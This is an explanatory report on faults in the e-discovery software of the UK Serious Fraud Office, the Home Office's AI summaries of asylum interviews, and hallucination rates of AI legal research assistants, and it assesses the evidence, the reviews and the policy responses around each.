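The SFO began using Axcelerate for new cases in about 2018. Before that it used a program called Autonomy Introspect, and long-running cases stayed on the old system for years.

A search program needs a rule for where each word ends. Most people expect it to ignore punctuation, so that a search for "bribe" finds the word at the end of a sentence. The SFO's version of Autonomy treated six characters as letters: the full stop, colon, forward slash, @, % and £. As a result, "bribe" followed by a full stop counted as a different word from "bribe".

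Users could get round this with wildcards, which are symbols that stand for other characters. An asterisk stood for any number of extra characters, and a question mark stood for exactly one but did not match a colon. The SFO's explanation implies these results:

| Text in the document | Search: bribe | Search: bribe? | Search: bribe* |
|---|---|---|---|
| bribe | Found | Missed | Found |
| bribe. | Missed | Found | Found |
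| bribe: | Missed | Missed | Found |
| bribes | Missed | Found | Found |
| bribery | Missed | Missed | Found |

A search for "bribe" missed a document only if every mention of the word touched one of the six characters, so long documents were unlikely to be missed. If one mention in ten comes just before a full stop, a document with a single mention has a 10% chance of being missed, and a document with two mentions has about a 1% chance. The missed documents would mainly be short emails and messages. A search for a surname would also fail to match it inside an email address, where a full stop or an @ sign usually touches the name.

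The SFO calls this the "punctuation feature". It says that its training and written guidance explained how to use wildcards, and that it encouraged case teams to run overlapping searches so that one might catch what another missed. But it later found that the teams on two unrelated cases had not known about the problem and had designed their searches without allowing for it.

Christopher Houssemayne du Boulay, a defence lawyer who acted in both collapsed prosecutions, writes in the *Law Gazette* that he has worked with many such platforms and never seen another set up this way. In his account, the SFO chose the settings in 2009, and some of its technical staff seem to have known about them. Nobody told the defence, even when the SFO invited it to propose search terms. Shahid reports that searches using those terms had the same gap until the problem came to light.

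The inspectorate was more sympathetic. It warned of a common belief that search terms are infallible, when no system can search millions of documents and return everything relevant. Blair and Maron's experiment supports that, but their searchers failed mainly because they could not guess the right words, whereas an SFO investigator could choose the right word and still miss the document. Anyone could have discovered this in a few minutes by adding a test document that said "I have paid a bribe." and searching for it.

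### Files that never opened

The second fault occurred earlier in the process, when the software unpacked files. In late 2025 the SFO discovered that Autonomy had failed to process some container files (files that hold others, such as zipped folders) in the SFO's case against former executives of London Mining. According to Shahid, more than 40 container files were affected, holding 600,000 items. Houssemayne du Boulay adds that many of the items were new to the case and that the containers had been untouched for years.

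Neither better search terms nor a sample of the set-aside documents could have found any of this, because the contents were not in the system. Catching such a failure means comparing what went into the system with what came out, listing every file that did not open, and making someone responsible for trying to open them again.

UKAuthority's *Serious Fraud Office reviews use of e-discovery software* describes a separate fault in Axcelerate, an encoding issue that affected how some words appeared in documents loaded into the system. Computers store letters as numbers, and an encoding is the table that matches one to the other. If software applies the wrong table, "café" can turn into "cafÃ©", and a search for the correct spelling no longer finds it. The SFO corrected the fault, informed the defendants concerned and undertook to tell future defendants through pre-trial hearings.

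The punctuation problem came from how the software was configured, and it was made worse because the people who knew about it did not make sure that others did. The container and encoding faults arose when the software processed files. None of these faults came from machine learning, such as a classifier ranking a document wrongly, so they are not evidence against technology-assisted review, and a better classifier would not have helped with the containers.

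The SFO told Shahid that it now uses the technology-assisted review features built into Axcelerate. Outsiders cannot easily judge how well these features work. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026), summarising the SFO's annual report, found few details of how the SFO uses them.

### The G4S and London Mining prosecutions

The punctuation problem emerged in a fraud case against former executives of the security company G4S. In summer 2022 the SFO wrote to the defence about a key document that supported the case of Richard Morris, formerly chief executive of G4S UK and Ireland. The SFO said it had originally missed the document "because of the punctuation", but did not explain what that meant. About six months later, ten years into its investigation, the SFO abandoned the prosecution by offering no evidence, and the defendants were acquitted.

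The search fault was one of several causes. The inspectorate found that the SFO had not planned disclosure properly at the start and had kept poor records of its decisions. The case had had many managers, and the SFO had struggled to keep its disclosure officers. Internal checks relied on information from the case team, which tended to be too optimistic. For comparison, the inspectors examined a successful SFO prosecution involving the Balli Group, in which one manager stayed for all six years and the team set out its approach to disclosure early. Two cases are too few to separate the effects of software from those of staffing, but they suggest that the punctuation problem may have lasted so long because knowledge of a strange search setting is easily lost when staff leave.

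In their April 2024 report, the inspectors also concluded that replacing Autonomy had reduced the risks seen in the G4S case, and that the SFO's systems for recording and monitoring seized material were sound. Within two years the SFO had reported the encoding fault in Axcelerate and the unopened containers in Autonomy. Inspectors relying mainly on two case files and written procedures could easily miss such faults, for the same reason the case teams had.

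After finding the containers in the London Mining case, the SFO conceded that it could not be ready for trial. In February 2026 it offered no evidence against two former executives and a consultant whom it had accused of bribery. Particle News' *SFO drops London Mining bribery case after disclosure failures* gives the SFO's reasons as long delays to the trial, difficulties in obtaining and reviewing material, and problems with witness evidence, so the unopened files were not the only reason. The day after the SFO dropped the case, the inspectorate said it would prioritise a planned review of the SFO (Crosby, 2026, *Watchdog Prioritizes SFO Review After Disclosure Failings*).

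Both cases ended before a jury heard them, so neither led to a wrongful conviction. But they still harmed the defendants, who spent years under suspicion, and the public, who never learned whether the allegations were true.

### The review of 66 convictions

The more serious worry was about people already convicted in cases where the SFO had used Autonomy. In reply to a freedom-of-information request, the SFO acknowledged that it had known by October 2022 that the punctuation problem affected more than one case. In 2024, in reply to another request, it refused to disclose how many cases it was reviewing. The following February, Matthew Wagstaff, its interim director of legal services, published a fuller account in *Initial findings of our e-discovery review*.

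The SFO identified 66 past cases with convictions and reviewed them in up to three stages. First, an official looked for documents from the time that described how the team had approached disclosure. If these mentioned the punctuation problem, or showed that the team had followed the written guidance on Autonomy, the review usually ended there. It also ended if the team had not relied on search terms, or if the terms allowed for punctuation, for example by using asterisks. If the records left doubt, the official looked for more records and spoke to staff who still worked at the SFO. The case went to a senior lawyer, who could order new searches, only if doubt remained or the team had clearly not known about the problem.

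The SFO also applied a stricter legal test than the one for disclosure before a trial. Under a 2014 Supreme Court judgment, *Nunn*, prosecutors must make further inquiries after a conviction if there is a real prospect of finding something that affects the conviction's safety. They must then disclose anything new that might give arguable grounds for an appeal. A document that the defence should have received before the trial may not meet this test. The SFO's policy was to resolve doubts in the defendant's favour, but it expected to re-run only a selection of searches in most cases that reached that point.

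In February 2026, Emma Luxton (2026), the SFO's director of operations, announced in *Update on the Serious Fraud Office's e-discovery review* that the SFO had found nothing to cast doubt on any past conviction but still had three cases to review. According to HSF Kramer, the SFO completed the review in March with the same result.

Defence lawyers object that the SFO did not search enough to know whether any convictions were in doubt. By mid-2025 it had re-run search terms in only four cases. Houssemayne du Boulay wrote in 2026 that the number of cases with new searches was still unclear, and told Shahid that the SFO had resisted re-running searches in the reviews he knew about. The SFO replied that it had corrected the search terms wherever it needed to repeat a search, and had found no new material that cast doubt on a conviction.

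If a team had put asterisks on all its search terms, repeating the searches would achieve nothing. But a record that a team followed the guidance is weaker evidence than a new search, because people can follow guidance badly, and where the SFO found such a record it usually looked no further. Its finding is best read as "we found no problem by these methods", and for most of the 66 cases the methods may have consisted of reading old paperwork. The SFO could settle much of the argument by publishing how many cases ended at each stage, how many searches it repeated, and how many new documents it found.

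The SFO maintained that it had found nothing to cast doubt on past convictions, but at least one convicted person may challenge this in court. Coyle (2026), in *UK fraud agency defends cases after evidence doubts linked to software*, mentions reports that evidence the SFO disclosed during the review could be used in an appeal.

The unopened containers led to a second review, of about 20 cases. By February 2026 the SFO had resolved one and found no sign of missed material. The Serious Fraud Office's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025-26* (2026), published in July, mentions the review without giving a result, and HSF Kramer described it as ongoing. The SFO does not appear to have announced an outcome since then. Old paperwork is less useful in this review because someone has to open the containers to find out what they hold.

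Houssemayne du Boulay doubts that new software will fix the underlying trouble, writing that "the software was never the problem." He wants the SFO to obtain outside accreditation showing that it complies with the Forensic Science Regulator's code, which has been mandatory since 2023 for organisations that capture and process digital evidence. The SFO told Shahid that it is working towards accreditation but cannot complete the process until it moves to new offices, which it planned to do by the end of 2026.

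### The government's plans for AI in disclosure

While the SFO was reviewing its old cases, the government was considering how prosecutors should handle new ones. The barrister Jonathan Fisher made 45 recommendations in *Disclosure in the Digital Age* (2025). In February 2026 the retired judge Sir Brian Leveson added ten more on disclosure as part of a wider review of the criminal courts. The Home Office published the government's response to both in July 2026. That government has since left office, so its successor is now responsible for carrying out the plans.

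The government agreed to amend the code of practice under the 1996 Act to make clear that nobody has to review every item by hand. Officers will be able to use technology to find relevant material and pick out items that may meet the disclosure test, and prosecutors will be able to use it when deciding what to disclose. This partly confirms existing practice, because prosecutors already relied on search terms. But *Paint by Numbers, Disclosure by Algorithm* (2026), an analysis by Peters & Peters, a law firm that does criminal defence work, describes the change as the first official approval for identifying material without any human review. The Home Office insists that technology will remain an aid and not replace professional judgement. Both descriptions can be accurate, because a person may judge every document the software selects while nobody looks at the ones it rejects.

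In its response, the government promises a protocol on AI for all the agencies involved, covering human oversight, accountability, testing and record-keeping. It also promises a forum to agree how to measure the accuracy, security and value for money of disclosure tools. The forum will have two groups, one for police and other operational bodies and one that also includes judges and defence lawyers. The government has not yet set an accuracy standard. It first wants to map existing groups so that the forum doesn't duplicate their work.

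Fisher's recommendations 23 and 24 concern what the defence can find out about the tools. Both involve the disclosure management document, in which prosecutors explain how they are searching for and reviewing material. Recommendation 23 would give the defence this document at least seven days before the hearing at which the defendant enters a plea. The government considered it too early to commit to that deadline and worried that a fixed deadline would lead to hurried, poor-quality documents. It proposed a pilot, which depends on other decisions about court reform.

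Under Recommendation 24, prosecutors would describe the technology they used and the checks they made on it, and an officer would have to certify that any advanced technology was correctly configured and competently operated. The government accepted the recommendation in principle but rejected certification by individual officers after police and prosecutors raised concerns. It prefers organisation-wide checks.

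In the G4S case, the SFO could truthfully have reported that, as an organisation, it had training and guidance on the punctuation problem, but a particular team did not know about it. An officer who had to sign a certificate would have had a reason to ask how the search worked, but one who did not suspect a problem might still have signed in good faith. A certificate would help most if it came with a plain description of the search that the defence could check, including how it treated punctuation and which files failed to open.

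The government also agreed to explore a pilot of Fisher's "intensive disclosure regime" for the most complex cases. Prosecutors would have to give the court full details of how they had configured and operated their software, and a judge could order them to provide more. If the pilot goes ahead, the regime would deal with much of the difficulty in SFO cases.

### Automatic summaries and six million hours

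PoliceAI, a new national centre for AI in policing, will pilot tools that summarise digital material automatically, with the aim of offering them to all police forces in 2027. The schedules of unused material are an obvious place to use such summaries. Leveson recommended using them there, but only after successful pilots, and the government promised to test the tools in working conditions before wider use.

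Schedules need improvement, since their quality varies a good deal between agencies and forces. But the defence normally sees only the description of an unused document and must decide from that whether to request the document. If a summary of a long email chain leaves out the one message that supports an alibi, neither the prosecutor nor the defence has much reason to open the chain. A pilot should therefore measure how often summaries omit facts that matter to the defence, as well as whether the sentences they contain are accurate.

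In *AI to speed up justice under major disclosure reforms*, the press release that accompanied the response, the Home Office makes a much larger claim. It expects PoliceAI to free up about 6 million hours of police time a year by 2028, "equivalent to 3,000 extra officers". The press release gives no method for the estimate.

The arithmetic is consistent, at 2,000 hours per officer per year. That is slightly more than an officer on a 40-hour week works after holidays, so the number of extra officers is, if anything, a little low. The total also seems plausible, since 6 million hours spread across the roughly 145,000 police officers in England and Wales would be about 41 hours a year each, or less than an hour a week.

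But the estimate covers everything PoliceAI does, and the release does not give the share that would come from disclosure. Its only figure for disclosure work is the 532,000 hours officers spent in 2022/23 on disclosure and case files in cases where prosecutors later decided to take no further action. Saving all those hours would account for less than 9% of the 6 million. The total for disclosure in all cases is certainly higher, but the Home Office does not give it.

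The baseline for measuring any saving is also doubtful. According to the press release, officers now process and summarise every potentially relevant file by hand, and an average fraud case contains more than 4 million documents. At one minute each, those documents would take one officer 33 years. In large cases, investigators already use search terms and list many documents in blocks instead of describing each one. A calculation that assumed they read and summarised everything would therefore overstate the time saved.

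Time spent checking also reduces the saving. Suppose an officer needs three minutes to read a short document and describe it for a schedule. If software writes the description and the officer still spends two minutes checking it against the document, the saving is one minute. At that rate, saving 6 million hours a year through summaries alone would mean replacing 360 million descriptions written by officers. If the officer doesn't read the document, the saving is three times as large, but nobody knows whether the description is right. The 6 million hours should therefore be treated as a target until PoliceAI publishes error rates and measured times that include checking.

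### What the defence could still not find out

Peters & Peters accept that prosecutors need technology for cases of this size, and welcome the decision to include defence lawyers in the new forum. They are mainly concerned about what happens when a defence team suspects the software has missed something. To challenge a disclosure decision, lawyers may need to know what examples a classifier was trained on or what instructions a language model was given. Firms that do legal aid work may have neither the expertise nor the money to find out. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *AI Disclosure Reforms May Shift UK Fraud Fight Tactics* also expect the reforms to shift the arguments between prosecution and defence.

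The government responds that technology should get relevant material to defendants sooner, and that the protocol will require records that others can examine. It also accepted in principle Leveson's recommendation 87, which would let the defence propose its own search terms for unused material, subject to a judge's decision, and see the results. But in the G4S case, the defence was invited to propose search terms, and the terms failed because nobody had explained how the search worked. The right to suggest searches is much less useful without the information about tools that recommendation 24 was meant to provide.

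In 2025, the SFO refused a request for its Autonomy and Axcelerate manuals, arguing that criminals could use them to avoid detection and that releasing details of Axcelerate could harm OpenText's business. Those are reasonable grounds for not publishing the manuals, but weaker grounds for withholding the relevant settings from a defendant's lawyers, who could receive them under conditions set by a judge.

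The inspectorate adds that transparency cannot work unless both sides take part. It found that the SFO had tried to discuss disclosure early in the G4S case, while the defence engaged only as far as the law required. Defence lawyers have to act in their client's interest, and it may not always be in that interest to help the prosecution improve its searches. Fisher's intensive regime would require them to respond to the prosecution's plan and say whether they agree with its search methods.

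Peters & Peters also argue that neither side may have the skill to spot a flaw in the software, and that the plans lack independent technical experts. They suggest a statutory regulator or a single expert for both sides, but concede that a regulator might move too slowly and that an expert in every large case would be expensive. Listing the files that failed to open and planting a few test documents would require neither a regulator nor an expert, would cost little, and would have exposed both of the Autonomy faults.

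## Summaries of asylum cases at the UK Home Office

Asylum caseworkers at the Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, have had automatic summaries since April 2026. A language model condenses the interview in which a person explains why they fled their country, and a caseworker then decides whether that person can stay. A wrong refusal can send someone back to torture or death.

### What a caseworker has to decide

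A refugee is someone with a well-founded fear of persecution for a reason such as race, religion or political opinion. In *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools by Government* (2026), a legal opinion commissioned by the digital-rights organisation Open Rights Group, three barristers explain how caseworkers apply that definition. The caseworker first decides whether it is more likely than not that the applicant has the characteristic they claim, such as membership of a banned party, and fears persecution because of it. The caseworker then decides whether there is a reasonable likelihood, a lower standard, that the applicant would face persecution on return and get no protection.

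Few applicants can prove their story with documents, so a lot depends on whether the caseworker believes them. Caseworkers check whether the account is consistent with itself and with what is known about the applicant's country. The courts require them to consider everything that could be relevant to the claim, even if it deserves little weight.

Small details can therefore decide a case. Suppose an Ethiopian applicant says early in her interview that police arrested her in 2016, and later says 2024. She then explains that the first date came from the Ethiopian calendar, which runs seven to eight years behind the Gregorian calendar. A summary that included both dates but left out her explanation would make her look unreliable. In another case, a summary that gave only one of two conflicting dates could hide a real contradiction.

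### Two tools and their pilots

The Asylum Case Summarisation tool turns an interview transcript, which can exceed 50 pages, into a short summary. The Asylum Policy Search tool uses the Home Office's notes on conditions in each country to answer typed questions. According to Open Rights Group, both tools use OpenAI's GPT-4o, a 2024 model.

The Home Office tested the tools between May and December 2024. These are the main figures from the Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025):

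| | Interview summaries | Policy search |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers with the tool | 60, then 45 | 50 |
| Caseworkers without it | 15, then 15 | 30 |
| Cases logged with the tool | 334 | 270 |
| Cases logged without it | 95 | 214 |
| Average time saved per case | 23 minutes | 37 minutes |
| Survey replies used | 26 | 39 |
| Would keep using the tool | 65% | 54% |

Caseworkers logged their own cases. The 23 minutes saved was a 32% reduction, which implies that reviewing a transcript took about 72 minutes without a summary and 49 with one. When the government announced wider use, it claimed savings of up to an hour per case, according to the Electronic Immigration Network's *Home Office expand AI use asylum decision making after promising pilot results*. That is roughly the sum of the savings from the two pilots, but they took place in different offices and did not test the tools together.

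The Home Office picked offices that were available and did not report how it divided caseworkers between the groups. Only 15 people worked without summaries in each phase, so a few unusually slow readers could have changed the result.

The time saving also seems to exclude some of the time spent checking summaries. Technical specialists reviewed every summary before a caseworker could use it, and removed 9% as inaccurate or incomplete. The Home Office did not publish how long these reviews took. If a specialist needed 23 minutes to check a summary against a long transcript, there was no net saving.

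Users had mixed views of the summaries that passed. In the survey, 77% said the summary helped them understand the case quickly, but only 42% thought it contained the right amount of information, and 23% (six people) were not fully confident in it. The designers had left out references showing where in the transcript each fact came from, to keep the pilot simple. Some users said they saved little time as a result.

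The policy search gave references, and users found the information and references sufficient for 82% of their queries. Of those surveyed, 79% were confident that its answers matched the country notes.

### Whether the decisions were as good

The Home Office concluded that neither tool had made decisions better or worse. Reviewers had checked a sample of decisions from each group in Calibre, the department's quality-assurance system, and "sustained" a similar proportion of each. The barristers took this to mean that the two groups had reached similar outcomes. It more likely means that similar proportions passed the quality review, which would be better evidence for the Home Office's conclusion than similar outcomes, but still weak.

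Many asylum decisions fall short of the Home Office's standard even without AI. The borders inspector, Tuckett (2026), calculated in *An inspection of asylum casework* that 54% of sampled decisions met the standard in the year to October 2025, against a target of 75%. The Home Office did not publish the size of the sample reviewed in its summarisation pilot. If about half of decisions pass anyway, a gap of up to 11 percentage points between the pilot's groups could have been chance, even if reviewers had checked every case logged.

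Caseworkers in the pilot never used the 9% of summaries that specialists had rejected. The finding therefore applies only to summaries that had passed this check. The pilot did not test what happens when caseworkers receive the faulty ones too.

The Home Office also did not measure whether the right people received protection, or how many refusals judges later overturned. It checked for over-reliance by asking caseworkers whether the summaries had influenced them, and none thought they had. But people are often unaware of their own automation bias. Giving caseworkers some summaries with planted errors would have been a better test.

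### The Home Office's case for the tools

The Home Office needed to decide claims faster. At the end of September 2025, 80,841 people were waiting for an initial decision. The barristers accept that greater efficiency is a legitimate aim if caseworkers still consider all the relevant facts. However, Tuckett reports that in November 2025 the Home Office met its goal of fewer than 50,000 outstanding cases, five months before it gave all caseworkers the summaries.

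The Home Office's main defence is that a person makes every decision. Alex Norris, then the responsible minister, told Parliament this in the department's *Asylum* (2026), adding that caseworkers must read all the evidence and that quality checks assess whether they considered every document.

Illingworth (2026), in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*, objects that the 23 minutes were saved on reviewing the transcript, so the tool saves time only to the extent that the summary replaces the transcript. This is slightly overstated, because someone who already knows the outline of a case can read the transcript faster, and several users described the summary as a refresher. But the Home Office did not measure how much of the transcript people read, so nobody knows how much of the saving came from faster reading rather than skipping pages.

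Caseworkers also have reasons to skip reading the original transcript. In Tuckett's survey of 252 caseworkers, 84% said senior managers prioritised the quantity of their work, and 2% said quality. The barristers suggest keeping an audit trail showing that caseworkers have considered the original material, and using software that labels the transcript, for example by listing the paragraphs that mention torture. Such an index could also miss a paragraph, but it would direct caseworkers to the applicant's own words.

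### From a faulty summary to an appeal

Suppose the Ethiopian applicant's summary contains both dates but not her explanation. The caseworker finds both dates in the transcript and concludes that the summary is accurate. The refusal letter then says that the applicant contradicted herself. Her lawyer, who can obtain the transcript and the recording, has a good chance of finding the explanation and using it on appeal.

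An omission from the summary is harder to trace. The applicant might also have said that police visited her mother last month to ask where she was, which suggests that she is still in danger. If the summary and the refusal letter both leave this out, her lawyer can point out that the letter ignores the visit, but cannot tell whether the caseworker thought it unimportant or never read about it. The difference matters because ignoring relevant evidence can make a decision unlawful.

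The policy search could add to the problem by leaving out a warning that police were arresting members of her party, which would make her fear seem less well founded. Open Rights Group's *Automating the Hostile Environment* (2026) criticises the summary tool for summarising notes that are already summaries. Caseworkers are supposed to open the full note as well, but they may not read it.

An appeal judge can correct a wrong refusal, but appeals took nearly 50 weeks on average in early 2025. Each costs about £4,000, according to a report in *The Times* that the barristers cite. If an hour of a caseworker's time costs £30, saving 23 minutes is worth £11.50, so one extra appeal in every 350 cases would cancel the benefit.

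The Home Office might not notice such an increase. Tuckett found that, since changing its casework software, the department had been unable to give decision-making offices data on appeal results. Errors in the applicant's favour are even less likely to be discovered, because someone who has wrongly received asylum has no reason to appeal.

### What applicants know

The Home Office did not tell applicants about the summaries during the pilot. In August 2026 Anna Turley, Norris's successor, confirmed that applicants "are not specifically told" when caseworkers have used AI on their claims. They can get the transcript of their interview but do not see the summary. Their lawyers may know that every caseworker has access to the tool, but not whether anyone used it in a particular case.

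In reply to a freedom-of-information request, the Home Office said that the summary is only an extra aid and that the caseworker must still review the whole transcript. That argument depends on caseworkers doing so, which applicants cannot check.

The barristers argue that fairness entitles applicants to know whether and how the Home Office is using AI on their claim, and to see the summary. They think the Home Office is likely to be acting unlawfully by not telling applicants about its use of AI. Data protection law also gives people the right to see their personal data and have mistakes corrected. It has an exemption for immigration control, but the barristers cannot see how it would apply here. They do not consider the tools unlawful in themselves, and see no problem with using them if the caseworker properly considers all the original material.

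Showing applicants the summary would also have a practical benefit, because they know what they said and which parts matter most, and could spot an omission without rereading the transcript. Many would need an interpreter or a lawyer to check a summary in English, and disputes over wording could delay some decisions. Even so, sending the summary with the transcript would take little extra work and would help find errors that caseworkers and specialists miss.

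### Results since the roll-out

All asylum caseworkers have had the policy search since July 2025 and the summaries since April 2026. Between April and July 2026, Home Office specialists checked 203 summaries. The Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools* reports that 22% failed an initial assessment. The specialists reviewed 56 summaries a second time and failed 30, or 15% of the original sample.

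Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* contrasts these results with the 9% in the pilot. The comparison is rough because the Home Office seems to have used a different test. Illingworth quotes its explanation that a summary now fails if specialists find it "not useful as a case-orientation aid" or give it a low score for consistency. They also score whether it left out the most important facts, but a summary cannot fail on that score alone. In the pilot, a summary could be removed for missing information. More summaries failed the new test, even though it seems more lenient about omissions.

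If the 203 summaries were a random sample, the true failure rate on the second review is probably between 10% and 20%. Specialists no longer check every summary before use, so caseworkers now receive the faulty ones too. Open Rights Group calculates that the specialists checked 0.3% of summaries, but this assumes one summary for each of about 70,000 cases. The Home Office has not published the actual number of summaries.

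Caseworkers can report bad summaries to an email inbox, which received seven reports in four months. The specialists found more than four times as many failures in their small sample. Caseworkers may notice errors they do not report, but the inbox still cannot replace regular checks.

Less is known about the policy search. Tuckett found that its "effectiveness and reliability were varied", and Turley confirmed in August that the Home Office had stopped testing it. Of the 137 caseworkers who gave a view in Tuckett's survey, 55 agreed that AI tools had made them more productive and 38 disagreed. Tuckett also found that staff had misused general-purpose tools, including ChatGPT, in interviews and decision letters, although managers said they had dealt with this.

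The overall figures do not show the promised increase in speed either. According to Open Rights Group, caseworkers made about 42% fewer initial decisions per month after April 2026 than in the same period of 2025, and the average wait between interview and decision grew by 29%. Staffing, priorities and the mix of cases may also have changed, so these figures do not show that the tools slowed caseworkers down.

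### Calls to suspend the tools

Digital-rights groups want the Home Office to stop using the tools. Foxglove, which campaigns on technology and the law, asked it to pause the roll-out in 2025. In Computing's *Home Office AI tool for asylum decisions under fire*, Foxglove's head of strategy said people would not trust their lives to a chatbot whose work had to be thrown out nearly 10% of the time. Open Rights Group says summaries may be less accurate for people whose first language is not English. The pilot was too small to test for differences between all groups of applicants.

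The Home Office has released only redacted versions of its data protection assessments and has refused to publish the instructions it gives the summarising model. By late October 2026, neither tool was on the government's public register of algorithms. The Home Office says that development began before registration became compulsory and that it is completing the records retrospectively. *AI in Asylum Decisions* (Alsherif and Deen, 2026) reports that the Home Office also admitted not following the government's own AI Playbook. It cited the timing of the pilots, but the Playbook came out in February 2025, before either tool was fully rolled out.

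No court appears to have ruled on the tools yet, and the Home Office has no plans for an independent audit because it considers them at an early stage. The borders inspector may examine them next year. Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026) reports that the inspectorate has asked Open Rights Group for information as it chooses its next inspections, but that the inspectorate will not confirm which topics it is considering. The Home Office told WIRED that it monitors the tools regularly and will publish updated evaluations.

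## Legal research assistants and false citations in court

Lawyers also use text-mining systems to research the law. In the United States and other common-law countries, courts decide cases partly by following earlier judgments. A brief (a written argument to a court) therefore names the judgments that support each point and often quotes them. A judge who cannot trust those citations has to redo the lawyer's research.

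In June 2023, in *Mata v. Avianca*, a New York court sanctioned lawyers for citing cases that ChatGPT had made up. *AI Hallucination Cases*, Charlotin's online database of such decisions, lists ten fabrications in that case. LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, dominate the market for legal databases, and both offered AI research assistants as a remedy. These assistants use retrieval-augmented generation, which means they look up real judgments before a language model writes the answer. They make fewer errors than a chatbot that answers without looking anything up, but lawyers have got into trouble using them too.

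### How an assistant with real sources gets the law wrong

In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) asked three AI assistants the kind of question a lawyer might ask, such as whether an employer must make allowances for a disability that makes commuting difficult. They compared the answers with the sources the assistants cited.

The search can fetch the wrong material because similar words have different legal meanings. When the researchers asked about the "moral wrong doctrine", which concerns mistakes of fact by criminal defendants, Lexis+ AI drew on a source about "moral turpitude", an unrelated concept. Some questions also need legal analysis before the search. One bar exam practice question asked whether a court should dismiss a lawsuit over a fatal plane crash. The answer depended on negligence law, but Thomson Reuters's Ask Practical Law AI retrieved material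 about dismissing other kinds of case, such as bankruptcy and patent disputes.

A case can also be relevant but out of date. Lexis+ AI presented a California rule about searching cars as current law and cited *People v. Lopez*, the case that had overturned it. A judgment that overturns a rule usually discusses it at length, so a search for similar wording will rank that judgment highly.

A model may misstate a case even when it has found the right one. Judgments describe both sides' arguments and the lower courts' decisions before giving the court's own conclusion, called the holding. Westlaw's assistant gave the opposite of the actual holding in *Robers v. United States*, a Supreme Court case about repaying victims of loan fraud. In another answer, it attributed a promise about users' intellectual property to a court, when the defendant, a video game company, had made it.

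Finally, the model can invent text. Westlaw's assistant described a paragraph in the federal bankruptcy rules that does not exist. It also repeatedly stated rules from overruled cases without citing them. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the software added citations in a second step and left out any case marked as bad law. If so, lawyers had no citation to check for the statements most likely to be wrong.

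An invented case is relatively easy to catch because a search for its name finds nothing, but catching a misread holding requires reading the real case. Finding the cases by hand does not remove the risk. Charlotin describes a Kentucky lawyer who researched cases first and then asked ChatGPT to highlight the favourable arguments in them. The database lists three fabricated and two misrepresented cases in the resulting filing.

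### The 2024 test of Lexis and Westlaw tools

Magesh and colleagues prepared 202 questions and registered them publicly before testing, so they could not later drop the ones the tools answered well. Eighty were general research questions, 70 concerned a particular place or a changing area of law, 22 contained a false premise, and 30 asked for simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion. The researchers put the questions to the tools between March and May 2024.

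They graded the answers by hand. An answer counted as accurate if it was correct and cited sources that supported it. It counted as incomplete if the tool declined to answer or gave no source for its main points. A false statement, or a citation that did not support the claim, made it a hallucination. A fourth grader, who had not seen the first grades, checked 48 answers and agreed on 85.4%. These are the approximate results:

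| | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | Ask Practical Law AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 65% | 42% | 19% |
| Incomplete | 18% | 25% | 62% |
| Hallucinated | 17% | 33% | 17% |
| Average length in words | 219 | 350 | 175 |
| Hallucinations involving poor retrieval | 47% | 20% | 34% |
| Hallucinations involving a reasoning error | 28% | 61% | 49% |

GPT-4 without a legal database hallucinated on 43% of the questions, according to LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026).

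Ask Practical Law AI had the same hallucination rate as Lexis+ AI mainly because it left so many questions without a full answer. Excluding incomplete answers, 47% of its answers contained a hallucination, compared with 44% for Westlaw and 21% for Lexis+ AI.

Westlaw's answers were also longer, so they had more chances to contain an error. If errors were spread evenly through the text, lengthening Lexis+ AI's answers to 350 words would raise its error rate from 17% to about 26%. Length might therefore explain roughly half of the gap in error rates. Lexis+ AI more often worked from the wrong sources, while Westlaw's assistant more often misread suitable ones. Lexis users therefore had particular reason to look for a better case, while Westlaw users had particular reason to read the case cited.

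These results contradicted the companies' advertising. LexisNexis had promised "hallucination-free" linked citations, and a Thomson Reuters executive had told an interviewer that retrieval reduced hallucinations "to nearly zero". Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a hallucination. LexisNexis's links did lead to real documents, and the Thomson Reuters executive seems to have meant only invented cases, statutes and regulations. By that standard, as Magesh and colleagues point out, a tool that cited the same famous school segregation case for every question would never hallucinate. When they asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Luther A. Wilgarten, a fictional judge, it cited a real opinion by another judge.

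Clio's *Is AI Accurate Enough for Legal Work?* makes a better argument for the vendors, that the 17–33% range comes from challenging questions and that error rates are lower for routine drafting and summarising. Clio owns a competing assistant, Vincent AI, but Magesh and colleagues agree that their own figures do not estimate the error rate in everyday use. They chose hard questions because lawyers most need research on those. Hallucination rates were only slightly lower on the general questions, however, so a few unusual topics do not explain the result.

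The figures are also old. LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) advises caution because the researchers seem to have tested earlier versions of the products. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) still gave the 17–33% range in the present tense in June 2026. General models have improved a great deal since 2024. On one benchmark that Clio cites, OpenAI's o3 made serious factual mistakes in 22% of its answers, and the later GPT-5 did so in 4.8%. Legal assistants have probably improved too, but nobody appears to have published a comparable test of the 2026 versions of the Lexis and Westlaw tools. Independent testing is difficult because the companies restrict access to them.

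### AI tools and lawyers on 200 questions

The most useful later comparison is the October 2025 *VLAIR* study of legal research by Vals AI, a company that tests AI products. Its first legal report, in February 2025, covered tasks such as summarising documents and extracting facts from them. For the October study, law firms supplied 200 questions typical of private practice, along with reference answers. In July 2025, Vals AI collected answers from three legal products (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage), ChatGPT, and lawyers from a US firm who could use any resource except generative AI.

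Lawyers and law librarians graded the answers without knowing who or what had written them. Accuracy made up 50% of the score, the quality of the cited sources 40%, and presentation 10%. Overall, the AI tools scored 74–78% and the lawyers 69%. LawNext reports accuracy scores of 71% for the lawyers and 79–81% for the four tools. ChatGPT was as accurate as the legal products but scored 70% for its sources, while the legal products averaged 76%.

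The scoring may have disadvantaged the lawyers, who tended to write short, direct answers. Vals thinks they lost marks for omitting parts of the reference answer, and they received fewer zeros than the tools did. Graders also gave partial credit, so an accuracy score of 80% does not mean that 20% of the answers contained a hallucination. The results cannot be compared with those of Magesh and colleagues to measure progress since 2024.

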